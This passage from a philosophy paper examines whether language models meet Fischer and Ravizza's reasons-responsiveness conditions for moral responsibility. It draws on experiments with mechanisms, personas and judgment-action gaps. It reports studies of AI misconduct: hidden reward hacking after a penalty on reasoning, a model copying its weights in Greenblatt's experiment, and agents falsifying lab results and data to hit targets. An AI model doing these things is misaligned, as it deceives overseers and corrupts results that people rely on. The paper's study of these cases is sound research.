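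Sauter and Schirmer asked each question in three forms, with the options in both orders, and repeated every combination ten times, for 60 answers per dilemma. They ran the models at a temperature of 1 and turned off extended reasoning for the main test. Turning it on in a separate test made only a marginal difference. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The added context made nearly all models more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted more in response to suffering and family ties.

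In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the added context shifted human answers too. Family ties shifted them by 12.2 points, suffering by 10.5 and stated benefits by 8.3. But the dilemmas where context shifted people's answers most weren't reliably the ones where it shifted the models' answers most.

The study averaged over question forms and option orders, so these are unlikely to have caused the shifts. The consistent direction is also some evidence that the models responded to the content. But the study compares added context with no added context, which is like comparing the theft message with no message at all. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control for morally irrelevant changes. A sentence about the weather might have moved the answers too, and Shaw and colleagues' irrelevant stories moved GPT-4.1 by a similar amount on difficult dilemmas. The two experiments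 used different dilemmas and measures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the results are close enough to show why the missing control matters.

It is also unclear how many of the rewrites supplied a new reason. Killing the gang's leader saves the hostages in the original dilemma too, so adding that it prevents greater loss of life may only emphasize a reason already present there. A vivid description of screaming arguably does the same. Family ties are a better candidate for a new reason, since many people think we owe more to our relatives than to strangers. But reasonable people disagree about these dilemmas, so it is hard to say that any of the changes gave the models a *sufficient* reason to do otherwise, as the first clause requires.

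Sauter and Schirmer also recorded the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on dilemmas with and without the added context. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, and from the differences they calculated a direction in which the context tended to push it. Adding this direction made the model react more strongly to the context, and subtracting it weakened the reaction. General ability fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

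An intervention like this could be better evidence about the fourth clause than any number of prompts, because it acts on the process that produces the answer. If removing a model's internal representation of the theft stopped it from withholding payment and changed little else, the theft would be a good explanation of what it did. The Llama result doesn't show this. Sauter and Schirmer gave more weight to dilemmas in which the context had made the model more willing to break the rule, so the direction may partly represent a general push toward rule-breaking. Subtracting a large amount of it made the model less willing to break the rule than it had been in the original dilemma, as one would expect if the direction were partly a general push.

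### What the model writes about its reasons

Reading a model's written reasoning may seem easier than running controls. If B writes, "A thief controls this account, so I will not pay," it appears to have recognized the reason and acted on it.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, warns against this inference. She discusses a study that gave GPT-4 moral dilemmas and asked it to rate and rank the relevant considerations. Its answers matched an advanced stage in a well-known theory of moral development, and the researchers compared its level to that of graduate students. Semler replies that the training data probably contained similar reasoning, and that producing a moral reason as output doesn't show that the reason played any part in the decision. Model A could mention the theft in every run with the theft message, including those in which it would have withheld payment anyway.

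*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

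In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The experiment was small and not part of training any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more.

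Written reasoning still has some value. At the start of that run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts. But how much the text reveals depends partly on how developers trained the model, which a user usually can't learn from the text. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

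The reasons a model writes down can be wrong. It may cite the theft when it would have withheld payment anyway, or it may withhold payment because of the theft and write down a different reason. People also misreport their motives, and Fischer and Ravizza don't require an agent to describe its reasons accurately while acting on them. So the text can support the claim that a model acted for a reason, but we also need evidence of what it does when the reason is absent.

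### Whether a model can act for reasons at all

Some philosophers would say that even a perfect set of controls leaves out what matters for responsibility. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Joseph Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent who takes on commitments, and that such an agent's thoughts must mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that displays 22 degrees doesn't understand temperature, and its reading has meaning only because people interpret it. Keshet thinks that language models' outputs get their meaning in the same way.

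He also replies directly to theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. He is willing to accept that free will depends on responding to reasons, but he denies that models evaluate reasons or recognize them as reasons. He thinks their behavior follows statistical correlations instead, and that writing out intermediate steps doesn't change this, because models generate those steps by the same process of producing likely tokens.

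Statistical correlations and reasons may not exclude each other. Training may have given B a strong statistical connection between stolen accounts and withheld payments, and the theft may affect what B does through this connection. Keshet needs a further argument that if we can describe a process statistically, a reason can't explain the action it produces. His claims about meaning are meant to provide that argument, but they apply equally to A and B, so they can't explain why A's refusals look accidental and B's don't.

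Keshet also says that models don't endorse their outputs as commitments or regard their actions as their own. This part of his objection concerns Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement, not weak reactivity. His denial that models recognize reasons is more relevant, because if he is right, every model fails the third clause.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) gives a more permissive account of recognition. She argues that an agent can act for moral reasons without consciousness, meaning subjective experience. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and adjusting one's decisions accordingly. Suppose Aleks can get home quickly by a path on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice that the injury is morally relevant without counting it against taking the path, but he recognizes a reason only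 if he counts it against taking the path. Semler argues that recognizing a reason requires the information to play a certain role in evaluating actions, and that it can play this role without any accompanying feeling.

If Semler is right, a lack of consciousness doesn't prevent a model from satisfying the third and fourth clauses. A critic could say that an agent must feel the pull of a reason to be moved by it. Semler replies that people often follow their reasoning without feeling much, and that we wouldn't call someone unresponsive to moral reasons just because no feelings influenced their decisions. This seems especially plausible for a payment clerk, who can withhold a payment because an account was stolen while feeling little or nothing about it.

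But Semler doesn't think that existing models act for moral reasons. In her January 2025 thesis, which discusses models of the GPT-4 generation, she argues that they lack the beliefs, desires and intentions that intentional action requires. She adds that even if we set this aside, ChatGPT at best conforms to moral reasons without acting *for* them. Its developers trained it on human ratings of its answers, so when it declines to write something sexist, she thinks it is following the raters' preferences. She compares it to a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

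This comparison counts less against weak reactivity than against moral agency. The man doesn't act for a moral reason, but he keeps quiet because he recognizes that he would lose the women's company by telling the joke. If that is a sufficient reason to keep quiet, he is weakly reactive, since any kind of reason can satisfy the condition.

The comparison may also confuse how a model acquired a habit with what triggers it. Human ratings may explain why B learned to withhold payments from thieves, but no rater is present when the theft message arrives and changes what B does. Semler could answer that B would have learned to pay thieves if the raters had preferred that. But much the same is true of a child whose parents praise theft, and we don't usually conclude that a well-brought-up adult returns a lost wallet only for the praise. Semler replies that children later learn to reflect critically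 on moral principles, whereas she sees no sign that models trained in this way can. Her point may count against calling such models moral agents, but critical reflection isn't one of the four clauses.

The result depends on how much "recognizes" and "for that reason" require. If an agent must have thoughts that are meaningful to it, as Keshet believes, or genuine beliefs and intentions, which Semler denies to the models she examined, then no current model is weakly reactive on their accounts. That would be a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to apply the condition to machines, but it would also mean that current models don't trivially satisfy it.

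On a functional reading, which requires less, a model recognizes the theft if it uses the information in the ways that bear on whether to pay, and it withholds payment for that reason if this use causes it to withhold. The researcher could test this by adding that the supplier has since recovered and secured its account. If B is responding to the danger of paying a thief, it should go back to paying, even though the message still contains the word "stolen." She could also check whether B warns the clerk about the stolen account and pays the same supplier through a safe one.

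Some current models would probably pass such tests in simple cases. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment with Claude 3 Opus also suggests this, though it is debatable whether the information about training gave the model a sufficient reason to copy its weights. A model that passed would be weakly reactive on the functional reading because the theft explains what it does. Its sensitivity to word order would not contribute to that result and could make it harder to establish. The critic needs a reading on which a refusal caused by word order counts as a refusal because of the theft, but neither the demanding reading nor the functional one allows this.

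## Whether a new prompt leaves the same mechanism at work

A reaction counts toward weak reactivity only if it comes from the same kind of mechanism that produced the actual behavior. This is the second of Todd and Tognazzini's four clauses, and it is easy to apply to someone like the book thief, who would still deliberate in the ordinary way if the book cost more. It is much harder to say what has to stay the same when someone changes a language model's prompt.

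### Brown and Plezu

The same problem arises for human beings in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Their 1998 book describes Brown, who is addicted to a very pleasurable drug called Plezu. In a master's thesis on their theory, Taylor discusses a version in which Brown would turn the drug down if it cost $1,000. Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, so they infer that Brown's could also react to a price of $2,000. If he takes the drug at that price anyway, he is responsible.

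But suppose Brown refuses the drug only when he has a very strong reason, and this reason gives him "considerably more energy or focus" than usual. The natural conclusion is that his mechanism can react to strong reasons but not to weaker ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer and Ravizza conclude instead that a different mechanism is at work when he refuses. His refusal is then no evidence about the mechanism that leads him to take the drug on other days, so it is not a counterexample to their claim about reactivity.

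McKenna objects that nothing in the case supports this reading over the natural one, and this seems right. A runner who speeds up when a dog chases her is using the same legs as before, and extra energy looks more like the same mechanism working harder than like a different mechanism.

The reading also fits badly with what Fischer and Ravizza say about Fred, the agoraphobe who would leave his house only in a fire. A raging fire presumably gives Fred plenty of energy and focus, yet they count his escape as a reaction by the mechanism that keeps him at home. They might answer that the fire only gives Fred a greater fear to weigh against his usual one, whereas the strong reason changes how Brown deliberates. But either description could fit either man.

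In their replies to critics, Fischer and Ravizza admit that they lack a worked-out theory of mechanisms, and they invite readers to check whether they have sorted them consistently. In a passage of the 1998 book that Taylor quotes, they presuppose that each act has an "intuitively natural mechanism." That may be good enough for hypnosis and brain stimulation, but intuitions differ about Brown, and the theory's central claim about reactivity depends on which intuition is right.

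### Holding desires and values fixed

Ishtiyaque Haji, whose theory resembles Fischer and Ravizza's, is more specific about what has to stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds fixed the desire that leads directly to the action and the agent's evaluative scheme, which is roughly the values she uses to judge what is worth doing. A desire counts as the same in two scenarios if it has the same motivational base, meaning everything that strengthens or weakens it. For example, remembered pleasure might strengthen Brown's desire for Plezu, and worries about his health might weaken it.

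On this criterion, a severe addict acts from a different sort of mechanism than other people do. His desire has such a strong base that only a few reasons, such as the fear of immediate death, can move him, so he doesn't react to enough good reasons to act freely. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that the criterion gives Fischer and Ravizza the result they want about addicts and that they could accept it as a friendly amendment.

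Haji's criterion makes the mechanism easier to identify, but it removes the defense Fischer and Ravizza gave for their claim that one reaction is enough. The addict who refuses the drug to save his life still has the same craving and the same values, so by this criterion his refusal seems to come from the same mechanism. Weak reactivity requires only one such refusal, so Haji can deny that the addict acts freely only by requiring more than one.

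It can also be hard to apply. If a price of $1,000 makes Plezu less appealing to Brown, it has changed the base of his desire, and the scenario no longer counts. If he craves the drug as much as ever but also wants to keep his money, the scenario does count. An observer who sees him refuse can't tell which happened.

Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking instead whether the agent *as he actually was* would have recognized and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. Fischer called this a very nice suggestion but worried that the same difficulty would return, because we would still need a way to say which features of the agent have to stay the same across scenarios. The difficulty does return for a language model, because "the model as it actually was" could mean the trained model, the assistant that a company has set up with it, or the exact state of the computation when it answered.

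### One agent and five prompts

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as a customer-service agent and lets it issue refunds. The system prompt says it is a support assistant and tells it to keep refunds to a minimum. A customer writes that her new kettle leaks boiling water. The shop promises a refund for any dangerous fault, so the agent has a sufficient reason to pay, but it refuses.

A researcher then changes the prompt in five ways, one at a time, leaving the leak in place:

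- **New fact:** the customer adds that the water has scalded her hand.
- **Reworded request:** she makes the same complaint in different words.
- **New system prompt:** the shop replaces the instruction to minimize refunds with one to treat safety complaints as urgent.
- **Assigned character:** the customer asks the agent to answer as Robin, a retired safety inspector.
- **Irrelevant sentence:** she mentions that it has been raining all week.

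The agent pays in all five cases. Suppose that under each of these prompts it also refuses a refund to a customer whose kettle works but who dislikes the color. The leak therefore explains why it pays, even where a change of wording explains why it pays now and didn't before. Assume too that the agent recognizes the leak as a reason. The remaining question is whether the same kind of mechanism is at work.

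The mechanism could be at least three things: the trained weights, the weights together with the system prompt and assigned role, or the internal process active on a particular run. If it is the weights, any part of the prompt can change while the mechanism stays the same. If it includes the system prompt and role, those must stay fixed, and the model's next-token probabilities can vary only with the rest of the prompt. If it is the process on a single run, the whole prompt must stay fixed, so those probabilities are fixed too.

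| Change to the prompt | Weights | Weights, system prompt and role | Process on that run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New fact | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Reworded request | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| New system prompt | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Assigned character | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Irrelevant sentence | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |

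Philosophers who study knowledge face a similar difficulty, the generality problem. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so they have to say which process that was. According to *Belief-independent processes and the generality problem for reliabilism* (2005), they must not define processes so narrowly that each occurs only once, or so broadly that the same process produces beliefs that differ in how justified they are. The paper proposes treating certain processes as functions that take in information about the world and produce beliefs. A trained model is literally a function, but this doesn't solve the problem here, because fixing part of the input to *f* gives a different function. We therefore can't decide mathematically whether the shop's instructions are part of the mechanism or part of what it responds to.

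### The trained weights

The weights reading has the advantage of being definite. Anyone with access to the model's files can check whether two answers came from the same weights.

Treating the weights as the mechanism also makes weak reactivity very easy to satisfy. The model that refuses the kettle refund may, when helping someone else plan a hike, change the route because of a storm warning. That one reaction would be enough to make the refusal weakly reactive, even though the reaction occurred in a different job, under different instructions and in response to a different kind of reason. The condition isn't empty, since the model must react *because of* the storm, but hardly any capable model would fail it.

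Fischer and Ravizza have their own reasons to reject such a broad reading. Taylor contrasts their theory with that of R. Jay Wallace, who bases responsibility on a person's general powers of "reflective self-control" rather than on the mechanism behind a particular act. People under hypnosis still have these powers, so it seems Wallace must hold them responsible for what they do. He can reply that they aren't using the powers at the time. Fischer answers that Wallace would then need to explain why hypnosis excuses people and determinism doesn't. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this difficulty by looking at the mechanism that actually operates. They treat hypnosis as a different mechanism from ordinary deliberation, even though the brain is the same.

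A model's weights are more like a person's general powers, or even the whole brain, than like ordinary deliberation. If one brain can contain several mechanisms, one set of weights presumably can too.

In another respect, the reading is too narrow. Suppose the developer trains the model a little further so that it knows the name of a new kettle. This changes the weights, so strictly speaking, tests from before the update no longer count as tests of the same mechanism. But nobody thinks a clerk who learns a product name has acquired a new way of deliberating. A defender could require only the same *kind* of weights, but would then need to say what makes them the same kind, and the reading would be less definite.

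### The process on a single run

When a model reads a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers that depend on every token. Adding a sentence about rain changes many of these numbers. If the mechanism is this exact computation, all five prompts change it.

Replacing the researcher's five prompts with better ones would not solve the problem. On the strictest version of this reading, the same mechanism operates only if every intermediate number is the same. The probabilities for the next token are then the same too, so the model can do otherwise only if the random draw comes out differently, and a random draw is not a reason. No language model could therefore be weakly reactive, however well it handled complaints.

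The same would be true of people if we identified their mechanisms with the finest details of their brains. Taylor reports that McKenna made this point in a 2001 review, arguing that we couldn't plausibly hold such a mechanism fixed while varying the scenario. Taylor replies that responsiveness to reasons is a large-scale property, which we would miss if we described mechanisms microscopically. This seems a good reason not to use the single-run reading for models either. Nothing could pass the test on that reading, so we would learn nothing about the kettle agent in particular from its failure.

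A looser version would consider only the parts of the process that most affect the output. Perhaps a part of the model tied to the refund instruction has the most influence when it refuses, and a part tied to danger has the most influence when the customer mentions her scalded hand. A defender could then say, as Fischer and Ravizza do about Brown, that a strong reason has brought a different mechanism into operation.

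*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, the paper on autism, considers a similar move about human beings. It cites research that divides moral judgment into two processes, one that plans with a model of the world and one that relies on habits built up through reward. Fischer and Ravizza might say that these are two mechanisms, so a person could be reactive when using one but not the other. The paper argues that the processes interact closely and both contribute to any given judgment, so there is no empirical basis for counting them as two mechanisms. If both parts of the kettle agent influence both the refusal and the refund, then by the same argument they would be one mechanism, and the scalded hand would count after all.

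### Roles and personas

The role reading lies between these two and fits Fischer and Ravizza's own examples better than either. In one example, scientists secretly implant in Judith, a lifelong pacifist, an extremely strong urge to hit her friend. She could resist it if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Fischer and Ravizza think practical reasoning differs in kind from ordinary practical reasoning when crucial inputs are implanted in this way. An instruction to minimize refunds, which the customer never sees, may seem to do something similar to the model.

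Judith differs from a model in that she had a peaceful character before the scientists arrived, whereas a model has no life outside the training and instructions that other people give it. Fischer and Ravizza also use Judith mainly to make a point about ownership. Her new mechanism responds to reasons, but she hasn't taken responsibility for it, while Fred's phobia developed in a way that makes his mechanism his own. Her case therefore supports the idea that implanted motives can create a new mechanism, but not that every new system prompt does.

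Research on personas, the characters that a model can take on, gives better evidence. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave two small open models opposing system prompts, such as one that encouraged malice and one that discouraged it, and used the differences in the models' internal activity to find a direction for each trait. Adding a trait's direction to the activity made the trait stronger without any change to the prompt. They could also predict from the activity, before the model began its answer, how strongly the answer would show the trait. These predictions mainly distinguished one type of prompt from another, and were weaker among prompts of the same type.

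We would expect roughly this result if a role were a real unit inside the model. A new system prompt can put the model into a measurably different state that affects many of its answers. But an instruction to be malicious is a much bigger change than most companies make to a customer-service prompt, and the result doesn't show that every small edit creates a new mechanism.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play a much wider range of characters, 275 in all. The main difference in internal activity between characters was how closely each resembled the models' default assistant. Pushing the activity away from the assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities. Some long conversations had a similar effect without any change of system prompt, especially those about the model's own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users.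 Conversations about coding mostly kept the models close to the assistant.

So a model's persona can change while its system prompt stays the same. A system prompt can also change without affecting the persona. If the shop adds a line saying the manufacturer has recalled the kettle, it has given the agent a fact, as a manager might by sending a clerk a memo. It would be strange to say the memo gave the clerk a new mechanism. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment raises a related problem. Moving the same instructions from the user prompt to the system prompt changed more than a fifth of the models' moral verdicts. If every change to the system prompt creates a new mechanism, none of those changed verdicts counts as the same mechanism behaving differently, even though the instructions were the same.

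Haji's criterion suggests a better version of the role reading, which would hold fixed whatever plays the part of the agent's motives and values, wherever the text that sets them appears. The instruction to minimize refunds would be held fixed, but the recall notice could change. A request to answer as Robin may well change the agent's priorities, even though it comes from the customer. This version doesn't require a model to have genuine desires, but it does require a way to identify what plays their part, and measurements of personas are a plausible place to start.

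Even this version does little to answer the triviality argument, because rewording a request, adding a sentence about rain, or sampling again from the same prompt doesn't normally change the persona. A defender of weak reactivity therefore can't dismiss the critic's scenarios by saying that a different mechanism was at work, unless measurements show that the wording did change the persona. Claiming a different mechanism without such evidence would repeat the move that McKenna objected to in Brown's case. The requirement that the agent act *for* the reason has to exclude accidental refunds by itself.

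### Choosing a reading without a verdict

People may find it natural to call hypnosis a different mechanism from deliberation partly because they already think hypnotized people aren't responsible. If so, it would be circular to explain the difference in responsibility by the difference in mechanism.

Fischer and Ravizza can reply that they judge their theory as a whole, by its consistency and by how well it deals with hard puzzles. This isn't viciously circular, since scientists also adjust their categories as they learn which ones are useful. But the method has to start from some clear cases, such as hypnosis, seizures and ordinary deliberation, on which people broadly agree. There is no such agreement about whether a support assistant and Robin the safety inspector are one agent or two, let alone whether either is responsible for anything.

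In a note to his 2005 paper, McKenna sketches another way to decide when mechanisms are the same, by looking at how morally competent people interpret actions as showing a moral quality of will, such as concern for others or indifference to them. The support assistant's refusal might look indifferent and Robin's refund considerate, which would be some reason to distinguish two mechanisms. This could work well for human beings, but someone who sees only text in the kettle agent's replies has no quality of will to interpret. Anyone who does see real indifference there has already come close to treating the agent as something one can resent, and Fischer and Ravizza explain responsibility in terms of exactly such attitudes.

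The researcher may be able to choose a boundary without relying on an opinion about blame. She could record how the agent handles several hundred complaints in its usual role, then use the results to predict what it will do when she changes the wording, the system prompt or the character. If her predictions hold under new wording but fail under new roles, she has a reason to draw the boundary at the role. She should settle on the boundary before she looks at the kettle case, so that she can't move it to get the verdict she prefers.

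This would make the choice less arbitrary, but wouldn't fully settle it. Predictions get worse by degrees, and the data don't determine how much worse they must get before she is dealing with a new kind of mechanism. She would also need an argument that the best unit for prediction is also the one that matters for responsibility. That is plausible, since prediction and responsibility both depend on what an agent is disposed to do, but it is a philosophical claim that her experiment can't establish.

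The choice of reading can also affect which person seems to be at fault. On the weights reading, the shop's instruction to minimize refunds is part of the agent's circumstances, like an order from a manager. On the role reading, the shop helped to build the mechanism that refused the refund. A shop that wanted to blame the developer would therefore have a motive to prefer the weights reading, and the developer would have the opposite motive. Neither motive is evidence about what kind of mechanism refused the refund.

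## Whether the receptivity requirement already excludes erratic models

Moderate reasons-responsiveness requires both weak reactivity and regular receptivity, which concerns how well an agent recognizes reasons. Fischer and Ravizza could therefore concede that almost any model is weakly reactive and still have a demanding theory. Similarly, a pilot's license may require both a minimum age and a flight test, and the age limit isn't pointless just because most adults meet it. If erratic models fail the receptivity requirement, there is much less need to change the reactivity requirement.

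### The price of a ticket

Todd and Tognazzini explain regular receptivity with the example of someone who pays $50 for a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Suppose she would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket. One scenario like this would be enough for reactivity, provided that she also acted on the reason. But suppose she would not have recognized that $6 million was too high. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, unless she has some explanation that makes sense of this, she isn't responsible for buying the ticket, even at $50.

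Regular receptivity requires an understandable pattern of recognizing reasons, so recognizing a sufficient reason in one scenario isn't enough. Coates and Swenson illustrate why with the example of Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but doesn't see $1,001 or $5,000 as one. Eric is right that $1,000 is a reason not to buy the ticket, but he doesn't seem to understand why.

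An imaginary interviewer, whom McKenna describes as idealized, sane and reasonable, decides what counts as understandable. The interview takes place after the act, and the agent need only be disposed to give an explanation. Because the interviewer takes the agent's values and beliefs into account, an odd pattern can make sense. For example, a billionaire might be willing to pay $6 million but not $5 million for a concert because only the more expensive one raises money for a hospital she supports.

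Fischer and Ravizza don't expect perfection. Everyone makes mistakes, and they leave it to judgment how much regularity to require.

### Models that would fail the interview

Suppose the interviewer asks the invoice model about suppliers who overcharge. The model answers that an overcharge of $500 is a reason to withhold payment, that $600 isn't, and that $700 is, but only if the question begins with "please." No values or beliefs would make sense of these answers, so the model isn't regularly receptive. It may still count as weakly reactive because it refuses some bad invoice for a good reason, but it would lack the responsiveness that responsibility requires. The best argument for leaving the reactivity condition unchanged is that the receptivity requirement already excludes models like this one.

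Some real models have fairly unsteady judgment. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, what someone should do in 208 scenarios where breaking a rule would be advantageous. In 74 of them, the model's most likely answer did not appear in a majority of eight further samples. Paraphrasing a scenario changed the model's choice about 30 percent of the time.

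It is unclear whether a model this inconsistent would fail the receptivity requirement. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered some four-option questions twice, with the options reordered, and gave the same answer only 69 percent of the time. The tasks aren't comparable, and each option reflected a different value, so often none may have been clearly best. Switching between two defensible options isn't a failure to recognize a sufficient reason. Still, an interviewer who failed OLMo for inconsistency alone might have to fail many people too.

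Other models show a pattern that an interviewer could easily understand. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models stories in which someone witnesses a crime and might report it. The crimes had four levels of severity, from acts like a shove in a hallway to acts like a beating that breaks bones, and the offender ranged from a stranger to a family member. All six models favored reporting more often as the crime got worse and less often as the offender got closer to the witness. The test is much like asking about a series of ticket prices. But each result is an average over 27 prompts, which can rise smoothly even if the individual answers vary erratically.

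An interview can also make recognition too easy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found only one that gave models raw information and left them to pick out what mattered. Nearly all the others used scenarios that already highlighted the relevant features. A question like "Is a wrong bank account a reason to withhold payment?" also points out the relevant feature. A model could answer it perfectly and still miss the wrong account on page 30 of a supplier's file, so the interviewer should give the model the file instead.

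The definition also ignores false alarms, because it covers only scenarios in which a sufficient reason exists. A model that judges every invoice to be fraudulent is right about all the fraudulent ones, and its verdicts on them form a perfectly regular pattern. A defender can reply that the model doesn't *recognize* fraud, since it would give the same verdict on any invoice, and that the interviewer would discover this by asking about good invoices. This seems right, but the reply relies heavily on the meaning of "recognizes", as weak reactivity does on the meaning of "for that reason".

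### Right answers and erratic payments

Model A, from the earlier example of the stolen bank account, withheld payment almost as often when the supplier had merely moved offices as when the supplier reported the theft. Suppose again that A withholds payment because of the theft in only a few runs out of a hundred. Suppose also that in the interview A always recognizes that a stolen account is a reason to withhold payment and that a new office isn't, whatever the supplier, the amount or the wording.

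A is then regularly receptive and weakly reactive, so it satisfies the condition. Yet it withholds more than half of the payments that it knows it has no reason to withhold. If the theft had no influence on what A did, A would fail weak reactivity but still satisfy receptivity.

A defender might doubt that A really recognizes reasons, because what models write about their reasons is unreliable. That is a good reason to test A carefully, but it doesn't rule out a model that really recognizes reasons and still acts erratically. The defender can reply better by appealing to the requirement to hold the mechanism fixed. The interview and the payment are separate prompts, so perhaps A discusses invoices with one mechanism and pays them with another that isn't receptive.

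*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studied three open models that could judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. Information about whether the action was safe was still detectable in the models' internal activity when they were choosing what to do. But interventions that reliably pushed their judgments toward "block" changed their preferred actions much less than interventions aimed at the action itself.

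A defender could take the weak connection between judging and acting as a sign of two mechanisms. It could equally be a sign of one mechanism that recognizes reasons but seldom reacts to them, and the defender has a motive to prefer this description. The book thief can also explain in an interview why stealing is wrong, and his judgment had little influence on what he did. If a weak connection were enough to create a separate mechanism, he might no longer be responsible for the theft.

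### Experiments on judgment and action

According to a review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap between judgment and action widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. Reblitz-Richardson measured this gap by giving each scenario to a model twice, in separate calls. In one version, the model plays Dana, who works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, but the hospital will get a bonus if it reports less than 30, and the bonus would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. She can enter 38, enter 29 or ask for an extension. In the other version, the model reads about Dana and says what she should do.

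OLMo's stable judgment was that Dana should enter the true figure. When it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. Without the bonus and the threat to the jobs, it no longer entered 29 in most runs.

For the wider comparison, Reblitz-Richardson kept only scenarios in which OLMo had a stable judgment and broke the rule reasonably often. Most of OLMo's runs went against its own judgment in 19 percent of these scenarios, compared with 10 percent of matching scenarios with no incentive. In both kinds of scenario, OLMo reasoned before judging but had to act at once. Because the selection depended on the model's own actions, 19 percent isn't an estimate for scenarios in general. The incentive's effect was barely distinguishable from chance on this measure, but it was small and clear on a more precise measure based on the model's probabilities.

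Of the five models tested, only OLMo and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a detectable gap across the full set of scenarios. Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same starting weights as Meta's model, had none, so the gap depends partly on how developers finish a model's training. When OLMo and the Llama model reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back toward their own judgments.

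Dana's false entry is a poor example of erratic action because it has an obvious motive. A model that knows the honest answer and lies to save its job in the story resembles the book thief, and Fischer designed his theory to hold people like the thief responsible. The 10 percent of cases without an incentive are closer to erratic action, but some may be due to noise or lack of time to reason.

Larger models have shown the same gap in longer tasks. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025, since updated to cover models from 2026), Li, Fung and colleagues gave 12 models rules, a target and a simulated workplace in which breaking the rules would help them reach the target. In one task, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file are eligible. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7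 rewrote the lab results of the other 25.

The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok-4.20. The researchers then had models judge their own runs. Grok rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 as unethical. These ratings may overstate what the models recognized while they were working, because they had a scoring guide for misconduct when they judged. But the rules were in the agents' instructions from the start.

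Some of these results do look erratic. Li and colleagues gave every task in two versions, one that demanded the target and one that only presented it as desirable. In 80 of 473 completed pairs, or about 17 percent, the agent broke the rules in one version but not the other, and in 30 of these it broke them only under the milder instruction. Two other tasks required the agent to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and report the result. Across the models, agents broke the rules in 66.7 percent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5 percent when it was for a grant renewal.

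Faking data is wrong in both settings, and a model that can explain why in one can presumably do so in the other. The difference in setting may matter somewhat, because lying to a funding agency can have different consequences from lying to a journal. Each model also attempted each version of a task only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Even so, these results come close to the case of Model A, whose judgment is good but whose actions depend on things that should matter little.

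A gap between a model's judgment and its choice isn't always a failure to act on a reason. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has harmed his health, for instance by drinking heavily. The models held him responsible for his behavior about as much as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually preferred to choose at random and said that deciding by behavior would be unfair. They evidently didn't consider his responsibility a sufficient reason to deny him the kidney, so they had no such reason to react to.

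In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 condemned harmless but taboo acts but often helped with them anyway. It always refused in a scenario with explicit malicious intent. Someone can find a request distasteful without thinking that this is reason enough to refuse.

People's choices also don't always match the values they profess. Huang and colleagues compared the values that ten models professed in a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in everyday dilemmas. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people, where 1 is a perfect match. In the whistleblowing experiment, by contrast, the models' answers about what they would do were close to their judgments of what was right. But they only had to say whether they would report the crime, which is much easier than actually reporting a friend.

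### Tony's blind spot

An agent can also recognize reasons well in general but miss the one that matters. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. The victim's pain is a reason not to do it, but Tony cannot recognize it as one, though he has no such difficulty with anyone else's pain. He sees, for example, that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, and in at least one scenario he holds back because of it.

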